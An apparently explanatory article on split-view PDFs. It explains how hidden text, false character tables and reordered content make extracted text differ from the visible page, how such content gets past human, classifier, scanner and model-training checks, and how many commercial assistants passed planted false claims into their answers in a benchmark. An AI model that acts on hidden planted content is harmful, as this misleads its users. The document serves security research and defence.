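# How AI assistants read PDFs, and whether their processing routes protect against hidden content

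## How a PDF can show one text and contain another

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is designed to make documents look the same on every screen and printer. Adobe introduced it in 1993, and it became an international standard, ISO 32000, in 2008. People often send contracts, invoices, CVs and scientific papers as PDFs, and AI assistants now process many of them. Current uses include summaries, chat about a document, contract analysis, the clustering of legal files and the screening of job applications, according to *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk for the industry's PDF Association.

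A language model cannot read a PDF file directly. *Ingestion software*, meaning the parsers, converters and filters between the upload and the model, first has to turn the file into model input. If the model is *multimodal* (takes images as well as text), the software can draw each page and pass on the image. This image is the *rendered page*, which is what a person sees in a PDF viewer. Or the software can recover the characters from the file without using the image, which produces the *extracted text*. For most documents the two match, but they don't have to. When they differ, an assistant that works from extracted text answers questions using text that doesn't match what its user sees.

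Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call such files split-view PDFs and define what a faithful conversion would preserve. For a document $D$, let $V(D)$ be the set of claims a person can see on the rendered page, and $X_e(D)$ the set of claims in the text that an extractor $e$ returns. A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the summary or answer the user asked for. The conversion is sound if $X_e(D)$ contains no material claim that $V(D)$ lacks or contradicts. It is complete if $X_e(D)$ omits no visible claim whose absence would change the outcome of the task. Both conditions compare claims rather than characters, which seems right because one wrong digit in a payment date can matter far more than a lost hyphen.

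A *view mismatch* is any material difference between the rendered page and the extracted text. *Hidden content* is a narrower term for text that extraction returns but a person cannot see on the rendered page.

### What a page holds

The core of a PDF page is its content stream, a list of drawing commands. The commands set a font and size, move to a position, draw a line, place an image, or show text. The text commands contain numeric codes that select shapes from the font.

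The chapter *Text* in Adobe's PDF Reference distinguishes characters from glyphs. A character is an abstract symbol, such as the letter A. A glyph is one drawing of it, so the A of Helvetica and the A of Times are two glyphs for one character. A viewer needs codes and glyphs to display a page. Characters matter only when someone searches the document, copies text from it or has a screen reader read it aloud. Andrew Kirkpatrick of Adobe confirmed on a web accessibility mailing list that the instructions in the content stream need not have any direct connection to Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of the world's writing systems.

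The file may carry extra data for those later purposes. A font can include a ToUnicode table, which maps each code to one or more Unicode characters. Part of the page can have an ActualText entry, which gives replacement text for whatever the viewer draws there. Both are optional in an ordinary PDF, and neither changes what the viewer draws.

### Two paths from the same codes

Suppose the content stream contains the code 82. The viewer looks up 82 in the current font, finds the glyph description, applies the current position, size, colour and transparency, cuts away whatever falls outside the permitted area, and paints the rest. It doesn't need to identify the shape as an R to do this. Later commands may paint something else on top.

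An extractor starts from the same 82 and has to find out which character it stands for. *Extraction of Text Content*, the clause of the 2008 edition of ISO 32000 on this subject, sets an order of priority:

1. If the font has a ToUnicode table, the extractor uses it.
2. Without a table, a simple font (at most 256 glyphs) may still use a standard encoding or standard glyph names. The extractor turns the code into a glyph name and looks the name up in a list that Adobe publishes.
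3. A composite font, the kind that serves large character sets such as Japanese, may belong to a known collection. The extractor turns the code into that collection's identifier and the identifier into Unicode, again through a published table.
4. If all of this fails, there is no way to determine what the code represents, and the clause leaves the choice of character to the software.

Liu and Ming describe a different last resort, in which the extractor takes the raw code itself as a Unicode number. The wording of the 2008 clause permits that and almost anything else. This vagueness causes much of the trouble, because the many extraction libraries (common ones are pypdf, MuPDF, Poppler and PDF.js) each implement the order independently and resolve the unclear cases in their own ways. Two extractors can therefore return different strings for the same file without either having a bug in the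 usual sense.

An ActualText entry can override the result of this order. An extractor that uses the entry outputs its replacement text instead of the codes' own characters, which other extractors still return. The extractor must also put the characters in sequence, because the content stream records how the page is drawn and may list its pieces in any order.

The two paths have the same starting point but are independent after that. As Liu and Ming point out, ISO 32000 does not require their results to match.

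### Four families of view mismatch

Liu and Ming searched the PDF standard for places where the paths can diverge. Working from a machine-readable model of the standard's object definitions, they had a language model propose places where reasonable software might behave differently, and accepted a proposal only if test files confirmed it. For 154 of the 532 groups of test files, at least two open-source PDF engines produced different images or text, including 72 groups where the text differed. The researchers then merged groups with a common cause and kept only mechanisms that left the visible page stable. This left 25 mechanisms in four families, which they do not claim is a complete list.

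In the first family, *overridden text* (three mechanisms), the optional data contradict the drawing. A ToUnicode table may assign the character A to a code whose glyph is an R. The viewer then draws R and the extractor reports A wherever that code occurs in that font. An ActualText entry can do the same for a whole phrase. Everything drawn on the page is visible, but the extracted text is wrong because the extractor follows a false declaration.

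*Hidden content* covers eleven mechanisms and is what most people imagine when they hear of the problem. The text is in the content stream as ordinary codes, but a person looking at the page can't see it. The viewer may not paint it, or may paint it in the colour of the paper. It may also be beyond the edge of the page, under another object, on a layer that is switched off, or too small to see. An extractor that reads the codes without tracking how the viewer would paint them returns the hidden text along with everything else.

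A *changed reading order* (three mechanisms) needs neither false declarations nor invisible words. Take six items in a grid:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

A person reading a two-column table row by row gets A B C D E F. The program that made the file may have drawn the whole left column before the right one, which is a normal way to build a page. An extractor that follows the order of the drawing commands then returns A C E B D F, while one that uses the positions of the glyphs can recover the rows. The first extractor's output has all the original text, but the entries in each row are no longer next to each other. If the left column lists the terms of a lease and the right column has a yes or no for each, the extracted text lists all the terms and then all the answers, and a single blank cell on the right shifts every later answer by one place.

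Sorting text by position doesn't always put it in the right order, because that order depends on what the layout means. On a page with two columns, the text should be read down the first column and then the second. An extractor that read straight across the page would join parts of unrelated sentences.

The remaining eight mechanisms belong to *font decoding*. In these, the font information that the priority order calls for is missing or damaged. The viewer can still display the text because it needs only the glyph shapes, but the extractor has to guess the characters. It may use the glyphs' internal names, which need not correspond to what the glyphs look like, or it may group the bytes of the codes wrongly and turn a line of English into Chinese characters. Many harmless files have this problem. Software based on TeX, the typesetting system of mathematics and computer science, often embeds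 fonts without a ToUnicode table. When Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 high-confidence font-decoding findings from their scanner, all 30 were harmless, and most came from academic PDFs made with TeX.

Only the second family is hidden content in the usual sense. A filter for invisible text has nothing to remove in the other fourteen mechanisms, so it isn't enough to ask whether an AI assistant strips hidden text. How often each family reaches the models of commercial services has to be measured, and it varies a lot between services.

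### Why the format allows this

PDF's separate paths for drawing and meaning are older than language models, and they exist because the two can differ in everyday typography. Liu and Ming do not consider this separation a design flaw that needs repair, and ordinary uses of the format support their view.

The ligature is the simplest case. Good typesetting joins the letters f and i into one shape, so the page contains a single glyph where the reader sees two letters. Mark Stephens, in *How are Embedded CMAP tables defined in a PDF File?*, gives this as a reason for having separate values for display and extraction, so that a person who searches for "fine" can find the word even though the page has no separate f and i. The standard's example of a ToUnicode table maps ligatures to their component letters. Replacement text handles cases that a table of single codes cannot. For example, a decorative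 initial drawn as a picture has no character code, so without replacement text a screen reader would skip the first letter of the chapter. Copying and pasting use the same data.

Searchable scans contain invisible text on purpose. A scanner produces an image of a page, with no text that a computer can search. *OCR* (optical character recognition) reads the words from the image, and scanning software commonly adds them to the file, each at the place where it appears in the image. The added words are invisible so that they don't print over the original. According to Apryse, a company that sells PDF software, the two most common techniques are text that the viewer does not paint and text that is fully transparent. Leanpub's *How can I make the invisible OCR information on a scanned PDF* explains that the words lie alongside the rest of the page content and are not a PDF layer, although people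 often call them a hidden layer.

A legitimate scanned contract and a file with a concealed message can both rely on invisible text. An ingestion service that discarded all such text would protect its users from some hidden content, but it would also make many archives blank to any route that depends on text extraction. The two files differ in whether the invisible words match the page image, and a service cannot check this from the words alone. Even a legitimate scan can contain unintended view mismatches, such as a number that OCR misread.

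Wermelinger calls invisible content "omnipresent" in PDFs, and his examples include metadata, scans with OCR, and accessibility features. He also mentions digital redaction. A well-known redaction mistake is to draw a black bar over a name without removing the name from the file, so that an extractor still returns the name even though a reader sees only the bar.

### A precedent from 2017

People deliberately exploited the gap between a PDF's stored and displayed text before AI assistants existed. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017), presented at USENIX Security, showed that several online services could be made to process text that no reader of the document would see. These services extracted the strings from an uploaded PDF and ignored the fonts, because running OCR on every page would have taken too much computing time. The researchers used fonts in which characters did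 not map to their usual glyphs, so the stored text differed from the displayed text.

They tested this on three kinds of service. Academic conferences assign papers to reviewers by comparing frequent words in a submission with frequent words in each reviewer's publications. The researchers rebuilt the INFOCOM conference's assignment system using 114 committee members and 2,094 of their papers, and could steer a submission to a chosen reviewer by altering its stored words without changing the displayed page. Replacing all the stored text with gibberish would have reduced the similarity score in Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, to zero. Real essays never score zero because they share common phrases with other writing, so the researchers masked only part of the text and aimed for a plausible 5 to 15 per cent. They also submitted masked versions of five well-known papers to search engines. Bing,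 Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed them under words that the displayed pages did not contain, but the attack failed on Google.

Markwood and colleagues proposed a defence that avoids running OCR on the whole document. A document may contain perhaps 50,000 to 75,000 characters, but its fonts use only about 100 to 2,000 distinct ones. They argued that it is enough to draw each distinct character once, run OCR on the drawings and compare the results with the characters that the file declares. To avoid false alarms, they added a list of look-alikes, such as the Icelandic letter þ and the letter p. The check is well suited to false fonts, but it would not detect hidden text in a font whose glyphs all match their characters. It would also miss a changed reading order.

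Search indexes store the words in a PDF, and plagiarism detectors compare them. Since 2017, language models have also come to process PDFs, and they can act on the words as well.

### Indirect prompt injection, and four checks that hidden content may pass

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file, so that the model acts on them although its user never gave them. In direct injection, the user supplies the malicious instruction. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) takes this distinction from the security organisation OWASP.

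Injection and view mismatch often occur together, but either can occur alone. An instruction printed visibly on the page can still be an injection, and a hidden sentence can mislead the model with a false statement that contains no instruction. Liu and Ming tested only hidden false claims and altered answers, and they left open whether a model would obey a hidden command. Hiding an injection clearly helps the attacker, because the user has no chance to object. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) documents that job applicants and scientific authors have already tried this on automated readers.

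At most four safety checks can stop a doctored PDF from causing a harmful answer: a human reader, a text classifier, a file scanner and the model's own training. Hidden content may get past all four, each for a different reason.

The *human reader* looks at the rendered page before uploading the file, or goes back to it afterwards to check the answer. Services do not ordinarily display the extracted text next to the page, so even a careful reader compares the assistant's answer with the page instead of that text.

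A *text classifier* is a program that receives the extracted text and estimates whether it contains an injection. Thienpreecha and Subramanian describe the conversion to plain text as flattening. Flattening can discard the positions, painting state and fonts that would have explained why a passage was suspicious. Murray concludes that a method that works on text alone cannot tell a visible instruction from a hidden one. A strict classifier would flag his own paper, which quotes several malicious prompts in full view and hides none. A text classifier also has little to detect in a hidden sentence that merely states a wrong price, because the sentence looks like any other.

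A *file scanner* examines the PDF before or during conversion. Some scanners search the file's structure for features that can make the displayed text differ from the extracted text, but scans, ligatures and TeX fonts use the same features legitimately. Other scanners, including Murray's tool, render the page, apply OCR to the image and compare the result with the extracted text. This tests more directly whether the two texts differ, but it requires more computation and is subject to OCR errors.

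The *model's own training* is the last check. Developers train their models to take orders only from the user and the operator of the service, and to treat an instruction inside a document as content to report or ignore. This check acts on text that is already in the model's input, and it covers instructions but not false information. If the extracted text contains a false delivery date, a model that receives only that text and reports the date faithfully is behaving as trained.

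## How assistants turn a PDF into model input

Ingestion software can give the model a PDF's extracted text, images of its pages, or both. It can also index the text and give the model only the passages that seem relevant to the question. Or it can leave the file in a workspace and let the model open it with tools it chooses. Each of these is a *processing route*, and whether hidden content reaches the model depends largely on the route.

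On every route, the model receives its input as *tokens*, the units that models process and providers charge for. A text token is typically a short word or part of a longer one, and images use tokens too. A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take at once.

### The five routes

The simplest route is *text only*. The software runs an extractor on each page, joins the results, often adds simple markup for headings and tables, and places the text in the model's input next to the user's question. The model receives nothing else from the PDF, so any hidden sentence the extractor returns looks the same as visible text. Text that exists only as an image is lost. A scan without OCR text yields an empty string, and an ordinary contract loses its stamps, handwritten amendments and chart labels.

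With *page images only*, the software renders each page as an image and a multimodal model reads it. Alternatively, OCR reads the image and passes the words to a text-only model. Neither method uses the characters stored in the file, so hidden content stays out, apart from the borderline case of text too faint or small for a person to notice but still present in the pixels. False character tables and scrambled drawing orders also have no effect. But the model or OCR has to recognise every character from the image, so its accuracy on small print and long numbers depends on the resolution.

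Software can also send *text and images together*, usually with each page's text next to its image. This works well for ordinary documents because the text provides exact characters and the image shows charts, layout and handwriting. Adding images gives only limited protection against hidden content, because hidden words in the text still reach the model, though it may notice that they are missing from the image.

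In *retrieval*, the software extracts the whole text once, cuts it into passages and stores them in an index. When the user asks a question, a search selects a few passages to send to the model. Hidden content gets through if the extractor returns it and the search ranks its passage highly enough. Liu and Ming add that the cutting can split the affected text or merge it with other text. The search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question and doesn't check whether they are safe, so a false payment date can rank highly when the user asks about payment dates. Li (2026) points out in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that when people share an index, a doctored file can affect the answers other users receive.

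Many developers build such systems with LangChain, a software framework that offers a choice of PDF loaders. Liu and Ming could tell seven of these loaders apart by the text each returned for two test files. A user who knows that a company uses LangChain therefore still knows very little about the text its model receives.

An *agent* is a model that works in steps, running programs and reading their output before it chooses the next step. It may write a short script that calls an extraction library and answer from the result. It may also render a page and look at it, or inspect the file's internal structure. Li examined which tools coding agents picked for Office files, rather than PDFs, in October 2026. GitHub's Copilot CLI ran standard conversion tools and read what they returned. Google's Antigravity unpacked the files, and in one case it reported that a spreadsheet cell displayed 1,000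 but stored 1,000,000. Agents choose their tools in each run, so the same agent may take in hidden content in one run and catch it in another.

Li found similar variation within Notion, a document application that lets users choose the underlying model. All four models Li tried there began with extracted text. Grok 4.6 also used a vision model to read the rendered document, GLM-5.3 did so for one of the five test scenarios, and the other two never did.

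| Route | Hidden content | Text that exists only as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Reaches the model if the extractor returns it | Lost, unless the file already has OCR text |
| Page images only | Stays out, apart from borderline cases | Readable if the resolution is high enough |
| Text and images together | Reaches the model as text, but not in the image | Readable in the image |
| Retrieved passages | Reaches the model if the search selects its passage | Lost, unless OCR ran before indexing |
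| Agent with its own tools | Depends on the tools it picks | Depends on whether it renders the page or runs OCR |

### What the providers document

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe how their APIs (the interfaces through which other programs call a model) handle PDFs. None clearly offers a route that doesn't use extracted text.

According to a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system for the Claude models converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and provides the two together. Anthropic mentions no setting there for leaving out the text.

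OpenAI's models with vision also receive both the extracted text and the page images, according to a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *File inputs*. Developers can set the *detail* parameter to low, high or automatic, which means high for GPT-5.6 and later models and low for earlier ones. The parameter affects only the page images. OpenAI states that the extracted text stays in the input, so developers cannot use *detail* to send only the images. The parameter is recent, since the May 2026 copy of *File inputs* does not have it.

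According to Google's *Document understanding*, in a copy from October 2026, Google extracts the text embedded in a PDF and provides it to Gemini 3 models. This detail appears near the end of the guide, which also says that Gemini processes PDFs with "native vision" that goes beyond text extraction. A developer could easily take that description to mean that Gemini works from page images alone.

Google's *Media resolution*, also from October 2026, lists how many tokens a PDF page uses in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. The table gives 280, 560 and 1,120 tokens for the low, medium and high settings, each followed by "+ Native Text". It gives 560 tokens for the default setting, without those words. Read literally, the table would make the default an images-only route, the only one in any of the three companies' guides.

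The literal reading is probably wrong. Google says that Gemini 3 models receive the embedded text, and it makes no exception for the default. Liu and Ming also tested the Gemini 3 API with default parameters in March 2026 and found that hidden text changed the model's answers, which page images alone could not have caused. They did not test Gemini 4, so the question remains open for that model. Developers cannot tell from the bill whether it receives the embedded text by default, because Google charges for the page images but not for the embedded text.

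OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies and lets them choose the route a PDF takes to the model. Its *PDF Inputs*, in a copy from June 2026, lists three engines. The *native* engine sends the PDF directly to models that accept files. The *cloudflare-ai* engine converts the PDF to Markdown, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. The *mistral-ocr* engine, which OpenRouter recommends for scans, returns text and at most eight images. Its name suggests that it reads the rendered page, but OpenRouter does not say whether it also uses the embedded text. If the developer doesn't choose an engine, OpenRouter uses the native engine where the model supports it and a default parser elsewhere, so the same request can give two models different versions of one file.

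With *cloudflare-ai* and *mistral-ocr*, OpenRouter's response may also include the parsed content, which chat users ordinarily don't get, so the developer can compare it with the page. The native engine does not return the parsed content.

### Page and size limits

A file that is too long for one route has to take another, if the service accepts it at all. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, hosts Claude on its Bedrock service and states a page limit in its *API restrictions*. The wording of Anthropic's help article for the Claude chat product differed between a copy from March 2026 and Anthropic's copy from May.

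| Source and product | Copy from | Size limit | Page limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude API | November 2026 | 128 MB a request | 600 a request, or 100 if the context window is under 1 million tokens |
| OpenAI, API | November 2026 | Under 50 MB a file, 50 MB a request | None given |
| Google, Gemini API | October 2026 | 50 MB | 1,000 |
| AWS, Claude on Bedrock | June 2026 | None given | 100 a request |
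| Anthropic, Claude chat | March 2026 | 500 MB a file | 1,000, with text only above 100 |
| Anthropic, Claude chat | May 2026 | 500 MB a file | Images under 100 pages, text only over 1,000 |

These numbers go out of date quickly. The May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *PDF support* gave the maximum request size as 32 MB, and six months later the figure was four times as large.

Suppose someone has a 120-page contract. It fits in one request to the Gemini API, to OpenAI's API if the file is small enough, and to Claude with a context window of a million tokens. It is too long for Claude with a smaller window or for Claude on Bedrock. AWS advises splitting such files into parts of under 100 pages each or fitting more text onto fewer pages. The second suggestion is questionable because this route relies partly on page images, and dense pages are harder to read. In the Claude chat product, the contract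 would take the text-only route under the March wording. The May wording covers only files of under 100 pages and files of over 1,000, so the contract's route is unclear.

### Documented route switches

A *route switch* is a change of processing route that follows from something other than the document's content. The providers' documentation contains quite a few:

- *Vision.* OpenAI sends page images only to models that can take them. OpenRouter strips the images from *mistral-ocr* output if the model accepts none, and forwards the text.
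- *File type.* Google treats other document types as plain text, and OpenAI extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files. The same contract can therefore take the text-only route as a Word file and arrive as text and images as a PDF. OpenAI recommends converting a file to PDF when its charts matter.
- *Resolution.* On a literal reading of Google's table, choosing low, medium or high adds embedded text that the default lacks. OpenAI's *detail* parameter changes the sharpness of the images but not the route.
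- *Parser.* OpenRouter's engines produce different inputs for the same model.
- *Host.* On Bedrock's Converse interface, Claude received only extracted text unless the developer turned on citations, a feature that links the answer to passages in the document.
- *Page count.* The Claude chat product drops page images from long PDFs, at more than 100 pages in the March wording.
- *Place of upload.* Claude's chat product has a project area for files that the user wants to keep. Anthropic says that Claude uses text extraction only for these files, "except for multimodal PDFs", and the help article does not define that exception.

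The Bedrock switch is the least obvious, because the name "citations" doesn't suggest that it controls whether the model can see the page. In May 2026, Anthropic described it as a common reason Claude fails to see charts. The setting had no such effect in Bedrock's other interface, InvokeModel. Anthropic's November copy omits the passage, so the behaviour may have changed. Hosts can also differ in ways that only tests reveal, as Liu and Ming found when they compared GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's API and on Microsoft's Azure.

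Anthropic documents a smaller context window only as a lower page limit, so it does not appear in the list. A developer whose file exceeds that limit can split it and keep both text and images, or send only the extracted text. In the second case, the developer's own program makes the switch to text only.

Most of these switches drop the images and keep the text, which removes the only part of the input that matches what the user sees. OpenRouter's *mistral-ocr* may be an exception, if it works from the rendered page.

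### What 120 pages cost

Published token counts give a rough idea of why services drop images from long files. At Gemini's default of 560 tokens a page, the images of the 120-page contract use

$$120 \times 560 = 67{,}200 \text{ tokens}.$$

The low setting halves this to 33,600 and the high setting doubles it to 134,400. Google also lists 258 tokens a page, or 30,960 in total, but that figure probably applies to models older than Gemini 3.

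For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic estimated that a three-page PDF used about 1,000 tokens as text only and about 7,000 as text and images. At that rate, a 120-page PDF would use about 40,000 tokens as text only and 280,000 as text and images. A context window of 200,000 tokens could hold the text with plenty of room for a conversation, but text and images would fill it after about 85 pages. This agrees with Anthropic's warning that dense PDFs can fill the context window before they reach the page limit.

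These estimates are loose. Elsewhere in the same guide, Anthropic estimates that the text alone uses 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page. At that rate, the contract's text would use 180,000 to 360,000 tokens, at least four times the Bedrock figure. If that estimate is right for dense pages, a page's text can use more tokens than Gemini's image of it, and a service could in principle save tokens by dropping the text instead of the images.

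Extracted text is still worth keeping. At a given setting, a page image uses the same number of tokens whether the page is full or nearly blank, while extracted text uses only what the page contains. Text is also much quicker to produce. Li estimates that extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a vision model read it. The estimate seems to rest on timings for Office files, where a common extractor took 63 milliseconds and a tool that renders each document with two programs and has a vision model read both results took about 12 seconds. Rendering each document only once would narrow the gap, though probably not close it. Text also lets a service index a long report and send only the ten most relevant passages, whereas with page images alone it has to read the pages before it can tell which ones matter.

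Who pays also matters. API customers typically pay by the token and can decide whether the images are worth the money. Chat users pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the provider bears the cost of a long upload, and may bear it again with each follow-up question unless it stores the processed document for reuse. Liu and Ming inferred that Gemini's web chat switches routes somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, and they suggest cost as the likely reason. This explanation is plausible, but they had no direct evidence of Google's reasons.

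### What is only inferred about chat products

Anthropic's help article is unusual in documenting a switch between processing routes in a consumer chat product, although its two versions disagree on where the switch happens. According to Li, chat assistants convert uploads with proprietary software, and their providers do not document the extraction step. API guides cannot be relied on to describe this step, because a company's web chat and its API may use different ingestion software. Liu and Ming got different results from the two for most of the companies they tested.

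Researchers therefore have to infer the route from the answers. They upload a PDF whose extracted text contains a distinctive phrase that the rendered page lacks. If the phrase appears in the answer, extracted text must have reached the model. If it doesn't, the service may have sent only page images, its extractor may have skipped that kind of text, a filter may have removed the phrase, or the model may have received it and ignored it. The phrase's absence is thus much weaker evidence about the route than its presence. Liu and Ming accordingly describe the answers from Gemini's web chat as consistent with page images for short files and with text extraction for a 120-page file.

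The same method can narrow down which extractor a service uses, because extractors garble unusual files in different ways. Liu and Ming used a four-page test file to distinguish all 16 PDF tools in their collection. For commercial services, they treat a match as evidence of how the software behaves, not of which library it contains, because updates, OCR and clean-up steps can alter the output. The tools an assistant displays can also be misleading. Kimi's web chat once showed that it was using the PyPDF2 library, then gave an answer that did not fit that library's output.

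Repeated trials help show whether an assistant always uses the same route. Li gave each of four chat assistants five kinds of altered Office document, ten times each. Most assistants were misled either every time or never, which suggests that each has a fixed route. Claude was the exception, failing six times out of ten on one document and five out of ten on another. Li warns that companies can change their ingestion software without notice, so each result applies only to the product as it was when tested.

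Researchers can look directly at the model's input in applications that run a model on the user's own computer. Two popular ones, Ollama and LM Studio, convert the PDF themselves before passing anything to the model, so Liu and Ming could read the exact text that each application gave the model. Neither application's extractor used ActualText entries, so the false replacement text in those entries never reached the model.

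## How much hidden content reaches the models

Liu and Ming read the model input that Ollama and LM Studio produce, and found false text from 16 of their 25 mechanisms in Ollama's and from 17 in LM Studio's. Commercial services don't reveal their models' input, so the researchers had to judge those services from their answers. They tested seven services in March 2026 with the Split-View benchmark, a set of test files they have since published.

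### What the benchmark contains

Liu and Ming included a mechanism in the benchmark only if it left the visible page stable, at least one extractor returned text that differed from the page (an empty result did not qualify), and they could trace the difference to one dominant feature of the file. They compared the resulting 25 mechanisms with seven earlier works, including *PDF Mirage*, and found no exact match for 14 of the mechanisms.

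Every mechanism affects at least one tool, as expected under these conditions. It is more useful to know how many tools each mechanism affects and how often the error reaches an assistant's answer. The benchmark has a separate set of files for measuring each.

The first set tests extraction tools with 25 one-page PDFs, one for each mechanism. Each PDF contains a meaningless marker string that occurs in no other file. A tool fails on a file if it returns the marker, or the garbled characters that the mechanism should produce, where the page shows something else.

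The second set tests language models with 36 one-page documents that have ordinary content. In the *summary task*, the model receives a short news article and writes two or three sentences for a daily news brief. One article is about a library that reopened after repairs, but its extracted text contains an allegation about the renovation. The attack succeeds if the summary includes the allegation. In the *question-answering task*, the model must return only a short answer from the document. For example, the page may show a review code, while the extracted text has the same code with a few characters added. The attack succeeds if the model gives the longer code.

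Thirteen mechanisms can carry a whole false passage, so Liu and Ming assigned them mainly to the summary task. The other twelve change a few characters or the order of words, which suits question answering. Eleven of the first thirteen also have a question-answering version, which brings the total to 36. Liu and Ming rendered every document with ten PDF tools, inspected the images by eye, and kept the document only if none of them showed the false claim or answer.

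### Results for extraction tools

Ten of the 16 tools can both render a page and extract its text. For each of these, Liu and Ming compared the extracted text with the tool's own image of the page, so a failure cannot result from two programs drawing the file differently. The other six convert documents to text for other software, and for these the researchers checked only whether the false text appeared in the output.

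| Renders and extracts | Failures out of 25 | Converts to text | Failures out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFium | 22 | PyPDF | 20 |
| MuPDF | 19 | Docling | 18 |
| PDF Expert | 19 | PDFMiner | 17 |
| PDFBox | 18 | Unstructured | 17 |
| Poppler | 17 | OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| Foxit | 16 | LlamaParse | 10 |
| PDF.js | 15 | | |
| Xpdf | 12 | | |
| Ghostscript | 11 | | |
| Adobe Acrobat | 9 | | |

PDFium, the engine that displays PDFs in Google's Chrome browser, extracted text that did not match its own rendering on 22 of the 25 files. Adobe Acrobat did best, with 9 mismatches, but that count slightly understates its problems. Its text export failed on several of the font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming count a failed export as an outage, not a mismatch. An assistant that relied on Acrobat's extraction would get no text from those pages, which is safer than getting the wrong text but still leaves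 the user without an answer.

Hidden content gets through much more often than the other families. Across all 16 tools, the hidden text came out in 150 of the 176 combinations of tool and hidden-content mechanism, or 85 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for overridden text, 45 per cent for font decoding and 42 per cent for changed reading order. This is roughly as expected, because hidden text gets past any extractor that ignores painting, while a false declaration works only on an extractor that uses it.

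A false character table misled 13 of the 16 tools. False replacement text in an ActualText entry misled five of the ten rendering tools and none of the six converters, which do not use these entries. The converters are safe only because they lack this accessibility feature, so a developer who added it would remove the protection.

### How the benchmark scores a service

For each commercial service, Liu and Ming report how many of the 25 mechanisms affected its answers, here called the *exposure count*. They sent each test document to each service in ten separate API calls and counted a mechanism if any form of the attack succeeded in at least one of its ten calls.

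This rule favours the attacker, because one success counts as much as succeeding every time, and the eleven mechanisms with versions for both tasks get twenty attempts instead of ten. But a stricter rule would change little. In the summary task, 69 combinations of a mechanism and a service had at least one success, and 65 of these had eight or more out of ten. In the question-answering task, 100 combinations had at least one success, and 96 of these had eight or more out of ten.

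The researchers also took some care not to count false successes. For summaries, a program searched each answer for several keywords that appeared in the false claim but not on the visible page. Liu and Ming then read every summary that passed this test and rejected any in which the model merely warned about hidden text. For question answering, they counted only exact matches with the false answer.

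They also ran controls, using the same documents and prompts with the mismatch removed. The 36 documents, seven services and five trials each make

$$36 \times 7 \times 5 = 1{,}260 \text{ control runs},$$

and none of them produced the false claim or answer. The models were evidently not inventing these claims by chance, so the successes must come from the mismatches.

Ten calls are too few to estimate how often an attack works. Liu and Ming use the Wilson interval, a standard way to find the range of true success rates that are compatible with a small sample. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ calls, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

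$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 72 and 100 per cent, eight out of ten with 49 to 94 per cent, and none out of ten with 0 to 28 per cent. A mechanism that succeeded one time in five would have about an 11 per cent chance of failing in all ten calls, so the exposure counts may be slightly too low. But a given service usually either passes the false text to the model or doesn't, with few intermediate results, which suggests that most of the zeros are real.

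### Results for seven commercial services

Liu and Ming chose the most capable model from each company that accepted PDFs through an official API at the time, and used the default settings. The last column of the table below leaves out the eleven hidden-content mechanisms, so it shows the count that would remain if a perfect filter removed all invisible text and changed nothing else.

| Model and company | Exposure count | Without hidden content |
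|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI | 21 | 10 |
| Grok 4.2, xAI | 17 | At least 6 |
| Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI | 17 | 10 |
| Qwen-Long, Alibaba | 17 | At least 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic | 15 | At least 4 |
| GLM-5.1, Z.ai | 14 | 3 |
| Gemini 3, Google | 12 | 2 |

The figures marked "at least" assume that all eleven hidden-content mechanisms worked on the service. If some failed, more of the count must come from the other families.

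The models differ more in which kinds of manipulation they let through than in how many. GPT-5.4 let through all three kinds of overridden text, all eleven kinds of hidden content, six of the eight font-decoding faults and one of the three changes of reading order. All three changes of reading order worked on Qwen-Long, so its extractor probably follows the order of the drawing commands. GLM-5.1 let through every kind of hidden content but only one font-decoding fault. Kimi K2.6 let through only seven of the eleven kinds of hidden content, which suggests some filtering, but all three kinds of overridden text reached its answers.

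Gemini 3 has the lowest count of successful attacks, but ten of the eleven kinds of hidden content worked on it. The remaining two successes are harder to classify. Liu and Ming write in one passage that no font-decoding attack succeeded through Gemini's API, but in another they list font decoding among the families that did.

The exposure count is a poor ranking of safety because it gives all mechanisms equal weight, even though some are very similar, such as the two-column and three-column versions of the same change in reading order. An attacker needs only one mechanism that works and can test a file on the service before sending it to anyone, so Gemini, with a count of 12, is barely harder to attack than GPT-5.4, with 21. The count is more useful for assessing accidental errors, since an ordinary file with a damaged font or an awkward table will cause wrong answers on some services and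 not on others.

Page images made no visible difference to the totals. Liu and Ming describe Kimi, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1 as services that convert the PDF in a separate step before the model receives it. These three have an average count of 16, and the other four average just over 16. If GPT-5.4 already received page images along with the text in March, as OpenAI's vision models did by November, it had an accurate image of each page and still answered from the false text in 21 cases. Seven services are too few for a firm comparison, but the result does not support the idea that adding images to the text is enough protection.

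Developers also can't predict a service's behaviour from tests of open-source converters. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both repeated false replacement text from ActualText entries, but none of the six converters returned that text. The ingestion software for both models must therefore work differently from all six converters, at least as Liu and Ming configured them.

### Attacks that hide nothing

The last column of the table shows that the problem extends beyond white text on a white background. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each made errors on ten mechanisms where a search for hidden text finds nothing.

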